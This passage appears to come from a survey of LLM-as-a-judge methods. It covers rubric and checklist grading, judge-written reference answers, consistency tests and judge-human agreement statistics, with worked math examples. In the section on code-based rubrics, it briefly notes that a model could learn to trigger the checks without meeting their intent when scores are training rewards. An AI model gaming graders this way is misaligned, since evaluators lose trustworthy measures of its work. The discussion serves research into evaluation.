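The small drop without the rubric, 0.034, may understate the rubric's effect, because Spearman correlation doesn't show when a judge becomes uniformly stricter. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten reasoning models as judges on 600 question-answer pairs. The design of the judge rarely affected how accurately it told right answers from wrong ones, but detailed prompts lowered its leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching the judge model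 changed leniency by up to 56.1 points.

Their judges gave only right-or-wrong verdicts, so these figures don't apply directly to a five-point scale. They are still another reason not to compare scores from different judges or prompts.

### References written by the judge

Some source datasets had questions without reference answers. For these questions, Ye and colleagues used answers written by GPT-4, which later graded the responses. The grading prompt still labels every reference answer "Ground truth Answer".

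Suppose GPT-4 had written the reference for the problem about a, b and c, and had mistakenly chosen 1 × 5 × 10. The reference would then be 8. A response with the right answer, 6, could get a 1 for correctness, and the judge might also lower its robustness score while looking for an error that isn't there. A response that made the same mistake as GPT-4 would get a 5. Models that share GPT-4's weaknesses would benefit, including those trained on its outputs.

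GPT-4 would benefit most, because it was also one of the models being graded. Ye and colleagues report its scores in a column headed "Oracle", with 4.22 for both logical robustness and logical correctness on the full set. On any question where GPT-4 wrote the reference answer, its scores partly measure how well its response agrees with that answer.

Ye and colleagues reported that, in preliminary experiments, GPT-4 consulted the reference without relying on it entirely. Even so, the fall from 0.680 to 0.516 means that the reference had a large influence on the scores. Comparing the judge with the students would not reveal a bad reference, because the students saw it too. Someone would have to check the references independently, starting with those GPT-4 wrote for questions with a definite answer.

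Even a reference with no mistakes can mislead a judge if it is incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges used references to mark 624 answers to factual questions as right or wrong. They wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references left out acceptable alternatives. With references like these, a match is good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is weaker evidence that it is wrong.

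An incomplete reference matters less for the equation, which has only one right answer, than for a request with many good responses. A wrong reference is worse than an incomplete one, because then even a match isn't good evidence that the response is correct.

### Judging with and without a rationale

In the removal test, leaving out the written rationale lowered correlation by 0.046 for one judge from 2023. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether 13 newer models judge more consistently when they write an explanation first.

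Feng and colleagues used 650 questions with six answers each, which makes 15 pairs of answers per question. The judge chose the better answer in every pair, or called a tie, and then judged the pair again with the answers in reverse order. A consistent judge should make the same choice both times. In the easy version of the test, the six answers came from models of very different strength. In the hard version, all six came from the same model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, so they were closer in quality. The researchers ran the whole test once with judges that gave an explanation before the verdict and once with judges that gave only the verdict.

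This table gives the share of pairs on which five of the judges were inconsistent:

| Judge | Easy, with explanation | Easy, verdict only | Hard, with explanation | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2% | 8.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 15.2% | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 57.3% | 62.5% |

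On the easy pairs, 10 of the 13 judges became less consistent without an explanation. On the hard pairs, seven became less consistent and six became more consistent, though several of the changes were tiny.

Feng and colleagues attribute the split to ability, arguing that weaker judges need to explain their verdicts and the strongest don't. The results fit this only loosely. GPT-4o-mini was the second least consistent judge on the hard pairs when it explained its verdicts, and it improved a good deal when it didn't. Qwen3-4B hardly changed, while Qwen3-30B, a larger model from the same family, got much worse. Models such as Gemini-2.5-Pro also complicate the comparison because they work through a problem before they write their reply, so telling them to give only a verdict removes the explanation but not necessarily the reasoning.

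More reasoning did seem to help in a separate test, where the open model gpt-oss-120b gave more consistent verdicts as its reasoning effort rose through three settings, from low to high. Inconsistency also fell by 16.1% when a judge wrote one rubric for each question and reused it for every pair.

A consistent verdict can still be wrong, and choosing between two answers is a different task from scoring one against a rubric. For FLASK-style scoring, the direct evidence is still the modest drop from 0.680 to 0.634. A rationale also lets a person check the score. If the judge gives the response about a, b and c a 4 for robustness and names the missing case 1 × 5 × 10, a reader can verify that in a minute, but couldn't tell from the 4 alone what was wrong with the response.

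### What grading cost

In 2023, Ye and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 seconds and cost $0.06 to grade each query, while a human rater took 257.8 seconds and cost $1.30. At those rates, grading 1,700 queries would have cost about $100 with GPT-4 and $2,200 with people, who would have needed around 122 hours. Ye and colleagues still recommended using both, because GPT-4 gave higher scores to long responses and its own style of writing, while people got tired and tended to give scores near the middle of the scale.

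Prices have fallen a long way since. By late 2025, Feng and colleagues estimated that all 19,500 judgments in one run of their test would cost less than $7 with an inexpensive model, or under a twentieth of a cent each. They estimated that the human equivalent would cost $81,981, based on published rates per word fragment (token) rather than an actual bill. The $7 is a low estimate for judges that write explanations. At the quoted price of $0.15 per million input tokens, reading the prompts for the hard pairs would cost about $5.60, which leaves little for writing 19,500 explanations.

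## Checklists written for a single question

FLASK's general rubric for logical robustness requires the judge to work out what could go wrong in each solution. In the problem about a, b and c, the judge had to think of the missing case 1 × 5 × 10. A checklist can include that case in advance, so the judge only has to look for it.

### From a five-level scale to subquestions

Ye and colleagues tried question-specific checklists on FLASK-HARD, their subset of 89 expert-level questions. GPT-4 drafted up to five subquestions for each question, each corresponding to one of the skills on the question's label. The researchers then deleted by hand duplicates and subquestions that didn't fit the skills. They don't mention adding subquestions, so a requirement GPT-4 overlooked probably stayed missing.

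One of their examples is about the energy needed to make an antiproton, the antimatter counterpart of the proton. Suppose the method is to fire a proton at another proton that is at rest. A new proton has to appear along with the antiproton, so it's tempting to answer that the collision needs the energy of two proton masses, 2mc², or about 1.9 GeV. But the incoming proton has momentum, which the particles must still have after the collision, so some of the energy stays tied up in their motion. The cheapest outcome is for all four particles to move off together. In units where c = 1, with E and p for the incoming proton's total energy and momentum, this gives

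(E + m)² − p² = (4m)², where p² = E² − m².

The solution is E = 7m. Subtracting the proton's own mass leaves a kinetic energy of 6mc², or about 5.6 GeV.

A checklist for this version of the question might be (the wording is invented):

- **Logical robustness:** Does the response include the new proton that has to accompany the antiproton?
- **Logical robustness:** Does it account for the momentum of the particles after the collision?
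- **Logical correctness:** Does it give 6mc², or about 5.6 GeV?

The checklist replaces "Is the logic robust?" with two questions about particular steps. The tempting answer passes the checklist's first item but fails the other two, and the verdicts show that the mistake involved momentum.

Ye and colleagues' judge still scored each subquestion from 1 to 5. Scores were lower overall than with the general rubric, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the more specific requirements. The scale may also have contributed. A response earns a 4 if it is as good as the reference answer and a 5 only if it is better. No response can improve on a correct value of 6mc², so a judge that applied the scale literally would never give that answer a 5. The researchers report no human ratings made with the subquestions, so it isn't clear that the lower scores were more accurate. The subquestions did make the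 judge less sensitive to padding, but they took extra work to write and check, and the researchers used them only for the hard subset.

### Writing items and adding up the verdicts

Most later checklists don't use a rating scale. The judge answers "whether" instead of "how much", as Chen and colleagues put it in their survey. This only works if each item has a clear yes or no answer, and benchmark designers now have rules for writing such items.

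Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, describe a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems, 528 of them with their own checklists. The experts who wrote the items had to make each one check a single thing, avoid overlap between items and cover the whole ideal response. A judge also had to be able to check an item without seeing the reference answer. "Calculates the length of side AB" fails this last rule because it doesn't give the length, whereas "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters" passes. The median checklist has six items. (GIM's judges can still award partial credit on an item, so not everyone has moved to yes or no.)

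For math problems, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, use three kinds of item: steps a solution should contain, pitfalls that lower the score, and bonuses for especially good approaches. The points rule used for HealthBench, written as a formula, is

score = Σ pᵢvᵢ / Σ max(pᵢ, 0),

where pᵢ is the number of points for item i, negative for a fault, and vᵢ is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

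The formula treats the items as independent, but the steps of an argument usually depend on one another. One of Xie and colleagues' sample problems is an example. Nonzero numbers x and y satisfy x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4, and the task is to find xy + 1/(xy). Multiplying the equations gives xy + 2 + 1/(xy) = 12, so the answer is 10.

Suppose a response multiplies the equations correctly but expands the left side to xy + 1 + 1/(xy). It then writes "12 − 2 = 10" and gives 10 as the answer. With items adapted from theirs and invented points, the verdicts would be:

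| Item | Points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the equations to get 12 | 2 | yes |
| Expands the product to xy + 2 + 1/(xy) | 3 | no |
| Subtracts 2 from 12 to get 10 | 3 | yes |
| Gives 10 as the final answer | 2 | yes |

The score is 7/10. However, the third item depends on the second, because the 2 comes from the expansion. This response never derived a 2, so its subtraction has no basis and should not get three points. Counting the third item only when the second is also met, by replacing p₃v₃ with p₃v₂v₃ in the sum, lowers the score to 4/10. Without the final-answer item, which measures correctness, the reasoning score drops from 5/8 to 2/8.

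Xie and colleagues wrote the condition into the item, which begins "From xy+2+1/(xy)=12". Their bonus item, which rewards finding the answer by expanding the product, has no such safeguard. The judge must say yes if the solution "used that approach", and the faulty response did. In their scheme, the bonus adds 1 point here and the pitfall for a wrong expansion subtracts 1, so the two would cancel out.

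A valid solution can also score badly. Substituting y = 4 − 1/x into the first equation gives 4x² − 12x + 3 = 0, so x = (3 ± √6)/2 and xy = 4x − 1 = 5 ± 2√6. The reciprocal of 5 + 2√6 is 5 − 2√6, and their sum is 10. This solution scores 2/10 on the table above because it contains none of the three steps. A checklist for a problem with several solutions needs alternative items, or items that describe what a solution must establish rather than how it must do so.

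Weights can make a score misleading even when every item is sensible. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, measured how much of the full score a response keeps after failing one essential item. A response that fails only the expansion in the table keeps 70%, which could easily pass for a good solution, while the every-step rule of Guo and colleagues would give it 0. Aich and colleagues also found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics tended to give more weight to less essential requirements. However, five GPT-5.5 personas decided which requirements were essential, so this is a disagreement between human experts and a model, and the experts may sometimes have been right.

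Any total also fails to show where the errors were. In a sample of solutions from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, Xie and colleagues found that 18.2% of the steps in solutions with right answers were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were right. They had the judge link each checklist item to a step and rewarded the steps separately during training. Average accuracy on six math benchmarks was 72.5%, compared with 69.0% for training on a single total.

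### How accurately judges check items

A yes-or-no item is useful only if the judge answers it correctly. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on 2,458 items in the RuVerBench benchmark. Each item pairs one requirement with a long piece of work by an AI system, and human annotators decided whether the work met it. The 1,615 requirements for research reports fall into four categories, including "Logic", which covers chains of reasoning, causal relations and implicit conditions. The other 843 items are about coding and have no logic category.

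Peng and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages how often the judge accepts work that meets a requirement and how often it rejects work that doesn't. A judge that accepts everything therefore scores 50%.

| Judge | Format | Numbers | Facts | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview | 95.6% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 95.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 90.4% | 91.0% | 92.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.6% | 91.9% | 90.3% | 91.2% |
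| GPT-5.4 | 95.1% | 93.3% | 91.0% | 86.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 91.9% | 85.9% | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Median of all 18 | 93.8% | 90.7% | 88.9% | 86.9% |

Logic was the weakest category for 12 of the 18 judges, though Gemini did slightly better on Logic than on any other category. GPT-5.4 is the more worrying case, because its result on reasoning is 5 points below its overall figure of 91.4%, and a reader who saw only the overall figure would miss this.

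These results may slightly overstate how well the judges perform, because Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original requirements as ambiguous or impossible to verify, along with those that combined several conditions. Even with those requirements removed, two groups of human annotators working independently agreed on only 90.4% of the items (kappa 0.808). Measured against the final labels for the research reports, the human groups averaged 94.5% and Gemini reached 94.7% overall. This comparison favors the humans, because the final labels came from their own annotations after the researchers had settled the disagreements.

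Small error rates also add up over a checklist. If a judge had an independent 87% chance of getting each verdict right, it would get all of a six-item checklist right only 43% of the time.

Peng and colleagues read through the judges' mistakes and found two main kinds. Judges accepted partial evidence as if it met the whole requirement, or they added demands that the item didn't contain. On research reports, GPT-5.4 tended to accept partial reasoning, which may explain its low Logic figure. In the antiproton example, a judge with this tendency might accept a response that mentions momentum but never uses it in the calculation.

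Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict helped, but the gains mostly stopped after three to five votes. Adding a second model might help more, because on the research reports, Gemini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 shared on average only 16.1% of their errors.

The Logic items come from research reports, so they provide little evidence about mathematics. Xie and colleagues tested mathematics more directly. Two of them checked 664 checklist items from 100 math solutions by hand and compared their verdicts with those of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. They agreed with it on 89.3% of the items, with a kappa of 0.76. That is encouraging for a small judge, though it probably helps that many of the items specify an exact equation. The annotators had also designed the method they were testing, so a check by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

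The judge was less accurate at locating the relevant step. When both the judge and the annotators named a specific step for an item, they chose the same one 80.7% of the time. When the judge graded the same solutions again, it gave the same verdict 98.3% of the time, so most of its disagreements with people were probably not random.

### Turning items into code

Another option is to grade without an LLM judge. In *ExecRubrics*, Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) had language models translate written criteria into Python functions, which then scored the responses. Code can express relationships that a plain sum can't, such as prerequisites, alternatives and conditions that override everything else. If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, for example, the program can switch to a separate set of rules that rewards other antibiotics and penalizes an unqualified recommendation of amoxicillin.

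The researchers tested the programs on pairs of responses where one was known to be better. Three models each wrote three versions of the programs for each benchmark, some with access to tools for analyzing text.

| Method | HealthBench | ArgQuality | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written criteria with an LLM judge | 52% | 76% | 62% |
| Best of nine sets of programs | 53% | 91% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 choosing without a rubric | 64% | 90% | 79% |

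ArgQuality contains arguments and HelpSteer contains general requests. The best programs did well on both, though picking the best of nine after seeing the results favors the programs. Six of the nine beat the written criteria on ArgQuality and seven did on HelpSteer, but only one did on HealthBench, and it was barely better than chance. The judge applying the written criteria, Qwen3-30B, was fairly small, and a stronger one might have narrowed the gap.

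The programs are very fast, and the quickest set averaged under a hundredth of a second per response, compared with 1.7 seconds for the judge. They also return the same verdict every time, and anyone can read the rules. The rules can still be wrong, however, and one program set a maximum of 20 points although its positive parts added up to only 19. Dhole and colleagues also warn that a model could learn to trigger the checks without meeting their intent, especially if the scores were used as training rewards.

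The tests covered between 5 and 14 general criteria per benchmark and no math problems. For the problem about x and y, a program could easily confirm that the final answer is 10, and algebra software could check an expansion if the response stated it in a standard form. Writing a program to recognize any valid route to the answer, or to detect a step that relies on a false rule, would be much harder. Code therefore looks better suited to checking logical correctness than logical robustness, at least for answers written in ordinary prose.

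### What a checklist costs and what it can miss

Each checklist works for only one question, so writing them for a whole benchmark takes a lot of work. Patel and colleagues estimate that each GIM problem took about 11 person-hours, or roughly 9,000 hours for the whole benchmark. The checklist accounts for only part of that time, which also covers writing the problem, working out the answer and reviewing everything. Spending this much expert time makes sense mainly for a benchmark that many people will use, or for questions where a wrong grade would matter a lot. Marking schemes for mathematical proofs are a natural example.

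A model can write checklists far more cheaply. Xie and colleagues had GPT-5 solve each of about 16,000 problems several times, sorted the solutions by whether the final answer was right, and had GPT-5 compare the two groups to write the checklist items. The pitfalls therefore come from real mistakes, but they are GPT-5's mistakes, and the Qwen3 models being trained may make different ones. Sorting by final answer also puts solutions with a right answer but bad reasoning in the "correct" group, so a false step could end up as a recommendation.

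Another model, Gemini-3-Flash, judged 98.0% of a large sample of these items to be valid. But it judged each item separately, so the check couldn't detect missing items. Aich and colleagues ran into the same limitation when they damaged good rubrics on purpose. After they deleted half the items, the remaining ones looked as essential as before.

Xie and colleagues' checklists appear to have left out a good deal. In solutions with wrong answers, the judge found only 24.2% of the listed pitfalls. The sample that Gemini-3-Flash checked had about 1.2 pitfalls per problem, so most of the wrong solutions probably failed in a way that no pitfall described, though the judge may have overlooked some cases. Those solutions could still have lost points for missing steps. Solutions with right answers contained only 74.2% of the recommended steps. Some may have skipped necessary reasoning, and others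 may have used a valid method that the checklist didn't allow for.

An error missing from the checklist does the most harm when the final answer is right. For the earlier equation √(x + 6) = x, a sensible checklist might require the response to square both sides, find the candidates 3 and −2, reject −2 and answer 3. Response A does all four and gets full marks, even though it rejects −2 using the false rule that a negative number can never solve an equation with a square root. The general robustness rubric at least gives the judge a reason to question that rule.

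The checklist's writer could add an item requiring a valid reason to reject −2, but only if they anticipated this particular mistake. A catch-all item such as "contains no other false step" would cover unanticipated mistakes, but the judge would have to find them without help, as it does under the general rubric.

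## Agreement between judges and human raters

Close agreement between a judge's robustness scores and those of human raters is some evidence that the judge can find flaws that aren't on any checklist. Ye and colleagues measured this agreement for each skill in FLASK in 2023. Their main judge was the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the figures are out of date, but the difficulties in interpreting them recur in studies from 2026.

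### FLASK's human study

The ten KAIST students who checked GPT-4's labels also graded responses. All were graduate students or within a year of finishing a first degree, in fields such as computer science, mathematics and economics. Ye and colleagues drew 200 questions at random from FLASK. After a one-hour tutorial, each student graded 60 of them, so every question had three graders. For each question, the students saw the reference answer and unlabelled responses from GPT-3.5, Bard, Vicuna-13B and Alpaca-13B. They scored each response from 1 to 5 on the three skills GPT-4 had chosen, or marked a skill as irrelevant. This gave up to 7,200 human scores to compare with the judge's 2,400.

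The students and GPT-4 both ranked Alpaca last on most skills, and both gave Vicuna and Alpaca much lower logic scores than GPT-3.5 and Bard. That is a fairly easy test, because the models differed so much in strength. Ye and colleagues also calculated correlations over the individual scores, and compared FLASK's skill scores with a single overall score from the same judge:

| Judge | Spearman, overall score | Spearman, skill scores | Pearson, overall score | Pearson, skill scores |
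|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.360 | 0.424 | 0.450 | 0.449 |
| Claude | 0.352 | 0.432 | 0.391 | 0.458 |
| GPT-4 | 0.641 | 0.680 | 0.673 | 0.732 |

The researchers conclude that scoring by skill consistently brings judges closer to people. It did in five of the six comparisons, but the gain for GPT-4 was small (0.039), and the test favored the skill scores so much that some improvement was almost guaranteed. The students gave three scores per response, while the overall judge gave one, which the researchers copied to every skill. If the students gave a response 2 for robustness and 5 for correctness, and the judge gave it 3 overall, the 3 would count as the judge's score for both skills and couldn't match both of the students' scores.

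Even this improvement may not mean that GPT-4 noticed differences within a response, because some skills get higher scores than others. On the full set, GPT-4 gave Vicuna an average of 4.65 for readability and 2.26 for logical robustness. A judge could beat the copied overall score just by adding two points whenever the skill was readability. The results give weak evidence of this effect. GPT-4's Pearson correlation is 0.732 over all the skills together, while the plain average of its correlations for the twelve separate skills is 0.667.

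A better test would be to subtract correctness from robustness for each response that has both logic scores, then check whether the judge's differences correlate with the students'. A judge that copied its overall score into both skills would always have a difference of 0, and one that also added a fixed bonus to one skill would have the same difference every time, so neither judge could do well on this test. Ye and colleagues' tables don't include this comparison.

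### Robustness and correctness side by side

The results for the separate skills are more informative:

| | Logical robustness | Logical correctness | All twelve skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with each other (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.569 | 0.730 | 0.488 |
| Three runs of GPT-4 (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.854 | 0.925 | 0.835 |
| Students with GPT-4 (Pearson) | 0.780 | 0.896 | 0.732 |

Correctness has the highest agreement of all twelve skills in every row. Robustness ranks third or fourth, below correctness but above most of the other skills. The students agreed far less about readability, with an alpha of 0.089.

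For robustness, the Pearson correlation between GPT-4's scores and the students' was 0.780, and the alpha among the students was 0.569. These numbers don't show that GPT-4 agreed with the students better than they agreed with each other, because a consistently strict grader lowers alpha but not Pearson.

The choice of human score also matters. Researchers often compare a judge with the average of several raters, which is an easier target than any one rater because individual errors partly cancel out. If k raters spread their scores equally and correlate with each other at r, then

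correlation with the average = correlation with one rater × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r)).

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, measured this effect on answers to everyday questions in Indian languages. On one of their rubrics, judges correlated at 0.418 with individual raters and at 0.519 with the average of three. The raters correlated with each other at 0.474, so the formula gives 0.418 × √(3 / 1.948) = 0.519, which matches the measured value. The judges are therefore below the human level of 0.474 when compared with individual raters, but above it when compared with the average.

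Ye and colleagues don't specify which human scores they compared with GPT-4's to get the correlation of 0.78. If they used the average of three students' scores, and the students' robustness scores correlated with each other at about 0.57, GPT-4's correlation with a single student would be around 0.66.

The high alphas for repeated runs show only that GPT-4 was reliable. Ye and colleagues also had GPT-3.5, Claude and GPT-4 grade as three separate judges, and here robustness stands out. Agreement was 0.339 for robustness and 0.488 for correctness, and every skill except robustness fell between 0.461 and 0.496. (These figures may come from different responses than the earlier ones. The three models agreed better about readability, at 0.470, than three runs of GPT-4 did, at 0.329, which would be odd if they had graded the same text.)

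### Why robustness is harder to agree on

Ye and colleagues suspect that the three models disagreed about robustness because they differed in ability, most evidently in robustness and efficiency. Their results support this only in part. When GPT-4 graded these models' responses on the full set, the average scores ranged from 3.59 to 4.22 for robustness, from 3.66 to 4.22 for correctness, and from 4.14 to 4.54 for efficiency. The models differed nearly as much in correctness as in robustness, yet they agreed much more about correctness.

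The reference answer could explain the difference. A short reference answer helps a judge check the final answer but not the steps, so a judge's lack of ability would affect its robustness scores much more than its correctness scores.

The robustness rubric also leaves more room for interpretation. Response A, for example, reached the right answer through a false rule about negative numbers. One grader may recognize that the rule is false and give a 2. Another may treat the exceptions to the rule as a missed edge case, which earns a 4, and a third may notice nothing and give a 5. All three would give the answer a 5 for correctness.

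Part of the difference may be purely statistical. In this invented example, two graders score four responses, and on each skill they differ by one point on two of the four:

| | First grader | Second grader | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical correctness | 1, 1, 5, 5 | 1, 2, 5, 4 | 0.93 |
| Logical robustness | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 3, 4, 4, 3 | 0.13 |

With squared differences, the observed disagreement is 0.5 in both rows. The disagreement expected by chance is 7.43 for correctness and only 0.57 for robustness, because all the robustness scores are close together. Final answers are usually right or wrong, which pushes correctness scores to the ends of the scale, while robustness scores may gather in the middle. We cannot tell how much of the gap between 0.569 and 0.730 comes from this difference in spread without knowing the spread of the students' scores.

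The effect can be extreme. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators rated how comprehensive a model's reasoning was in cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Nearly all their ratings were 4 or 5, and alpha was 0.09. LLM judges' scores correlated only weakly with the annotators' average (0.16 to 0.33). Comprehensiveness was also almost unrelated to whether the model predicted the court's decision (r = 0.08 over 60 ratings of cases), though ratings that vary so little can't be expected to correlate strongly with anything.

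*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a related problem with checklists. A standard reliability statistic was 0.52 for one judge's yes-or-no verdicts, but an error-free judge would have scored the same, because the statistic depended largely on which responses the researchers had collected.

### Percentage agreement and kappa in 2026

Many newer studies ask judges to choose between two responses and report the percentage of choices on which judge and human agree. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, calculated both this percentage and Cohen's kappa for 21 judges in March and April 2026. Their benchmarks included 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, labeled for human preference, and 350 pairs from JudgeBench, which include math and coding and are labeled for objective correctness.

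| Judge | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench agreement | JudgeBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 95.6% | 0.875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 96.4% | 0.841 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 81.2% | 0.606 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.451 | 66.7% | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 66.4% | 0.283 |

These judges score almost the same on MT-Bench. On JudgeBench, where guessing would be right about half the time, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are nearly always right, while Llama 3.3 70B is right 66% of the time. Llama ranks fifth of the 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. A judge's agreement with people's preferences is therefore poor evidence that it can recognize a correct solution.

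Norman and colleagues emphasize that agreement rates on MT-Bench exceed kappa by an average of 38.6 percentage points. Chance agreement can't explain the whole gap, although they attribute the gap to it. They put chance agreement at about one third, since a verdict can be the first response, the second or a tie. An agreement rate of 85% would then give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78, well above the actual kappa values.

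Ties probably account for the rest. The percentages leave out every comparison that people called a tie, but kappa appears to include them. If it does, Gemini's kappa of 0.511 corresponds to about 67% agreement over all comparisons, and much of the gap comes from comparisons that people called a tie and the judge didn't, or the reverse.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are lopsided by design. One of the measures it uses instead is PABAK. For two categories, PABAK assumes that chance agreement is always one half, so it equals twice the raw agreement minus 1. For the earlier table in which the judge missed five of ten flawed responses, PABAK is 0.70 and kappa is 0.32, so PABAK, like the raw percentage, makes the missed flaws easy to overlook.

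*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for German legal reasoning, uses correlations, the average error in points, and kappa for the pass/fail decision. The average error shows when a judge is always too strict. *BenGER* also measures how reliable a single human grader is, to set a fair standard for the judge.

Norman and colleagues found that stable verdicts are weak evidence of quality. Qwen 3 8B had the highest self-agreement of the judges tested for it, 0.992. But when the researchers showed it every pair in both orders, it chose the response in one of the two positions about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. Its kappa on JudgeBench was 0.289. For all these results, the researchers turned off the built-in reasoning of models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may have made those models worse at judging mathematics.

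### Correctness and reasoning scores in statistics

Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff (2026), in *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?*, ran a test closer to FLASK's. Small language models answered 50 statistics questions, and doctoral students in statistics scored each answer from 0 to 5 for correctness, step-by-step explanation, and reasoning. Reasoning covers sound logic, justification and understanding of the concepts, so it is somewhat broader than logical robustness. As in FLASK, the human raters agreed most on correctness.

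Three models then graded the same answers with a reference solution in the prompt. The researchers compared the models' scores with the average human scores using Kendall's tau, which is the share of answer pairs that the judge and humans rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

| Judge | Correctness | Explanation | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B, fine-tuned on statistics | 0.474 | 0.521 | 0.476 |
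| Mistral-Nemo 7B, fine-tuned on statistics | 0.461 | 0.456 | 0.450 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 7B | 0.275 | 0.209 | 0.210 |

The two fine-tuned judges did about equally well on correctness and reasoning, unlike GPT-4 in FLASK, but the correlations are too low for this to be encouraging. Nagarkar and colleagues also broke ties at random before calculating tau. With only eleven possible scores, this adds a good deal of noise, which could hide a difference between the skills.

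One of their examples shows how badly a judge can fail even when given the solution. A gambler starts with $50, bets $1 at a time on a fair coin, and stops at $0 or $200. The task is to find the chance of reaching $200. In a fair game, that chance rises linearly from 0 at $0 to 1 at $200, so at $50 it is 50/200, or 0.25.

The graded response tracked the gambler's money in steps of $50, which could have worked, but then calculated a stationary distribution and got 0.0519. A stationary distribution describes how often a process is in each state over the long run, not which end it reaches first. DeepSeek scored the response 3.5 each for correctness, explanation and reasoning, labelled it "mostly correct", and flagged only how it had written the starting state.

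Nagarkar and colleagues found that the fine-tuned judges, too, were generally better at grading the stronger models' answers than the weaker ones'. This limits robustness scores, which are most useful when an answer is flawed. The three identical scores may also reflect a halo effect.

### When judges agree with each other

If several judges give a response the same robustness score, the score seems more trustworthy. However, judges can also agree because they overlook the same flaws. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this with five judges and three human raters, who scored 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. These are the average correlations between pairs:

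| Rubric | Judge with judge | Judge with human | Human with human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 |
| Hallucinations (invented content) | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 |

On the first two rubrics, judges agreed with each other about as well as people agreed with each other, but judges agreed much less with people. On task quality, which measures whether the answer met requirements that a grader can check, agreement between judges and people came much closer to the level among people. Logical correctness is also something a grader can check. Robustness is harder to classify, because whether a step is false isn't a matter of opinion, but a grader may need expertise to spot the error. None of the three rubrics measures logic, so the comparison is only suggestive.

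Averaging more judges helped where a single judge already agreed with people nearly as well as another human rater did. On task quality, a single judge had a correlation of about 0.49 with the average of two human raters. The third rater had a correlation of 0.55, and the average of two judges reached 0.57. (Mukherjee and colleagues report angles, and these correlations are their cosines.) On linguistic acceptability, a single judge reached about 0.25 and the third rater 0.43. The researchers estimate that averaging even an unlimited number of similar judges would reach only about 0.40.

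Repeated votes from one judge can also share errors. If a judge were right 70% of the time and its errors were independent, the majority of five votes would be right 84% of the time. But Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that errors in repeated votes from the same Qwen3 judge had a correlation of at least 0.94 on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs. Five votes from the smallest model raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

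Rewriting an unclear rubric is another way to increase agreement among judges. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, split rubrics into short clauses, found the clauses on which five judges disagreed most, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite those clauses without seeing any human scores. On news summaries, alpha among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646. Choosing the disputed clauses mattered, because rewriting the same number of other clauses left alpha at 0.572.

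Agreement with human experts hardly changed. Kendall's tau went from 0.501 to 0.494, and the 95% interval for the change was −0.037 to 0.021. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogue, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the standard Han and Kim set in advance. They didn't test whether the changes were small enough to count as no change, so a modest benefit or harm is still possible.

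The word "sound" in FLASK's correctness rubric, for example, is ambiguous. If an editor decided that it refers only to the final answer, the judges might agree perfectly about Response A, while human raters who took the word to cover the argument would still give it a lower score. The judges' disagreement shows which word needs clarifying, but someone has to ask the human raters what they meant by it.

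Judges sometimes interpret a criterion correctly and still record the wrong verdict. Han and Kim describe a criterion under which a response should fail if it asks the user follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response had asked such questions and should fail, but then recorded that it had met the criterion.

### Replacing the judge

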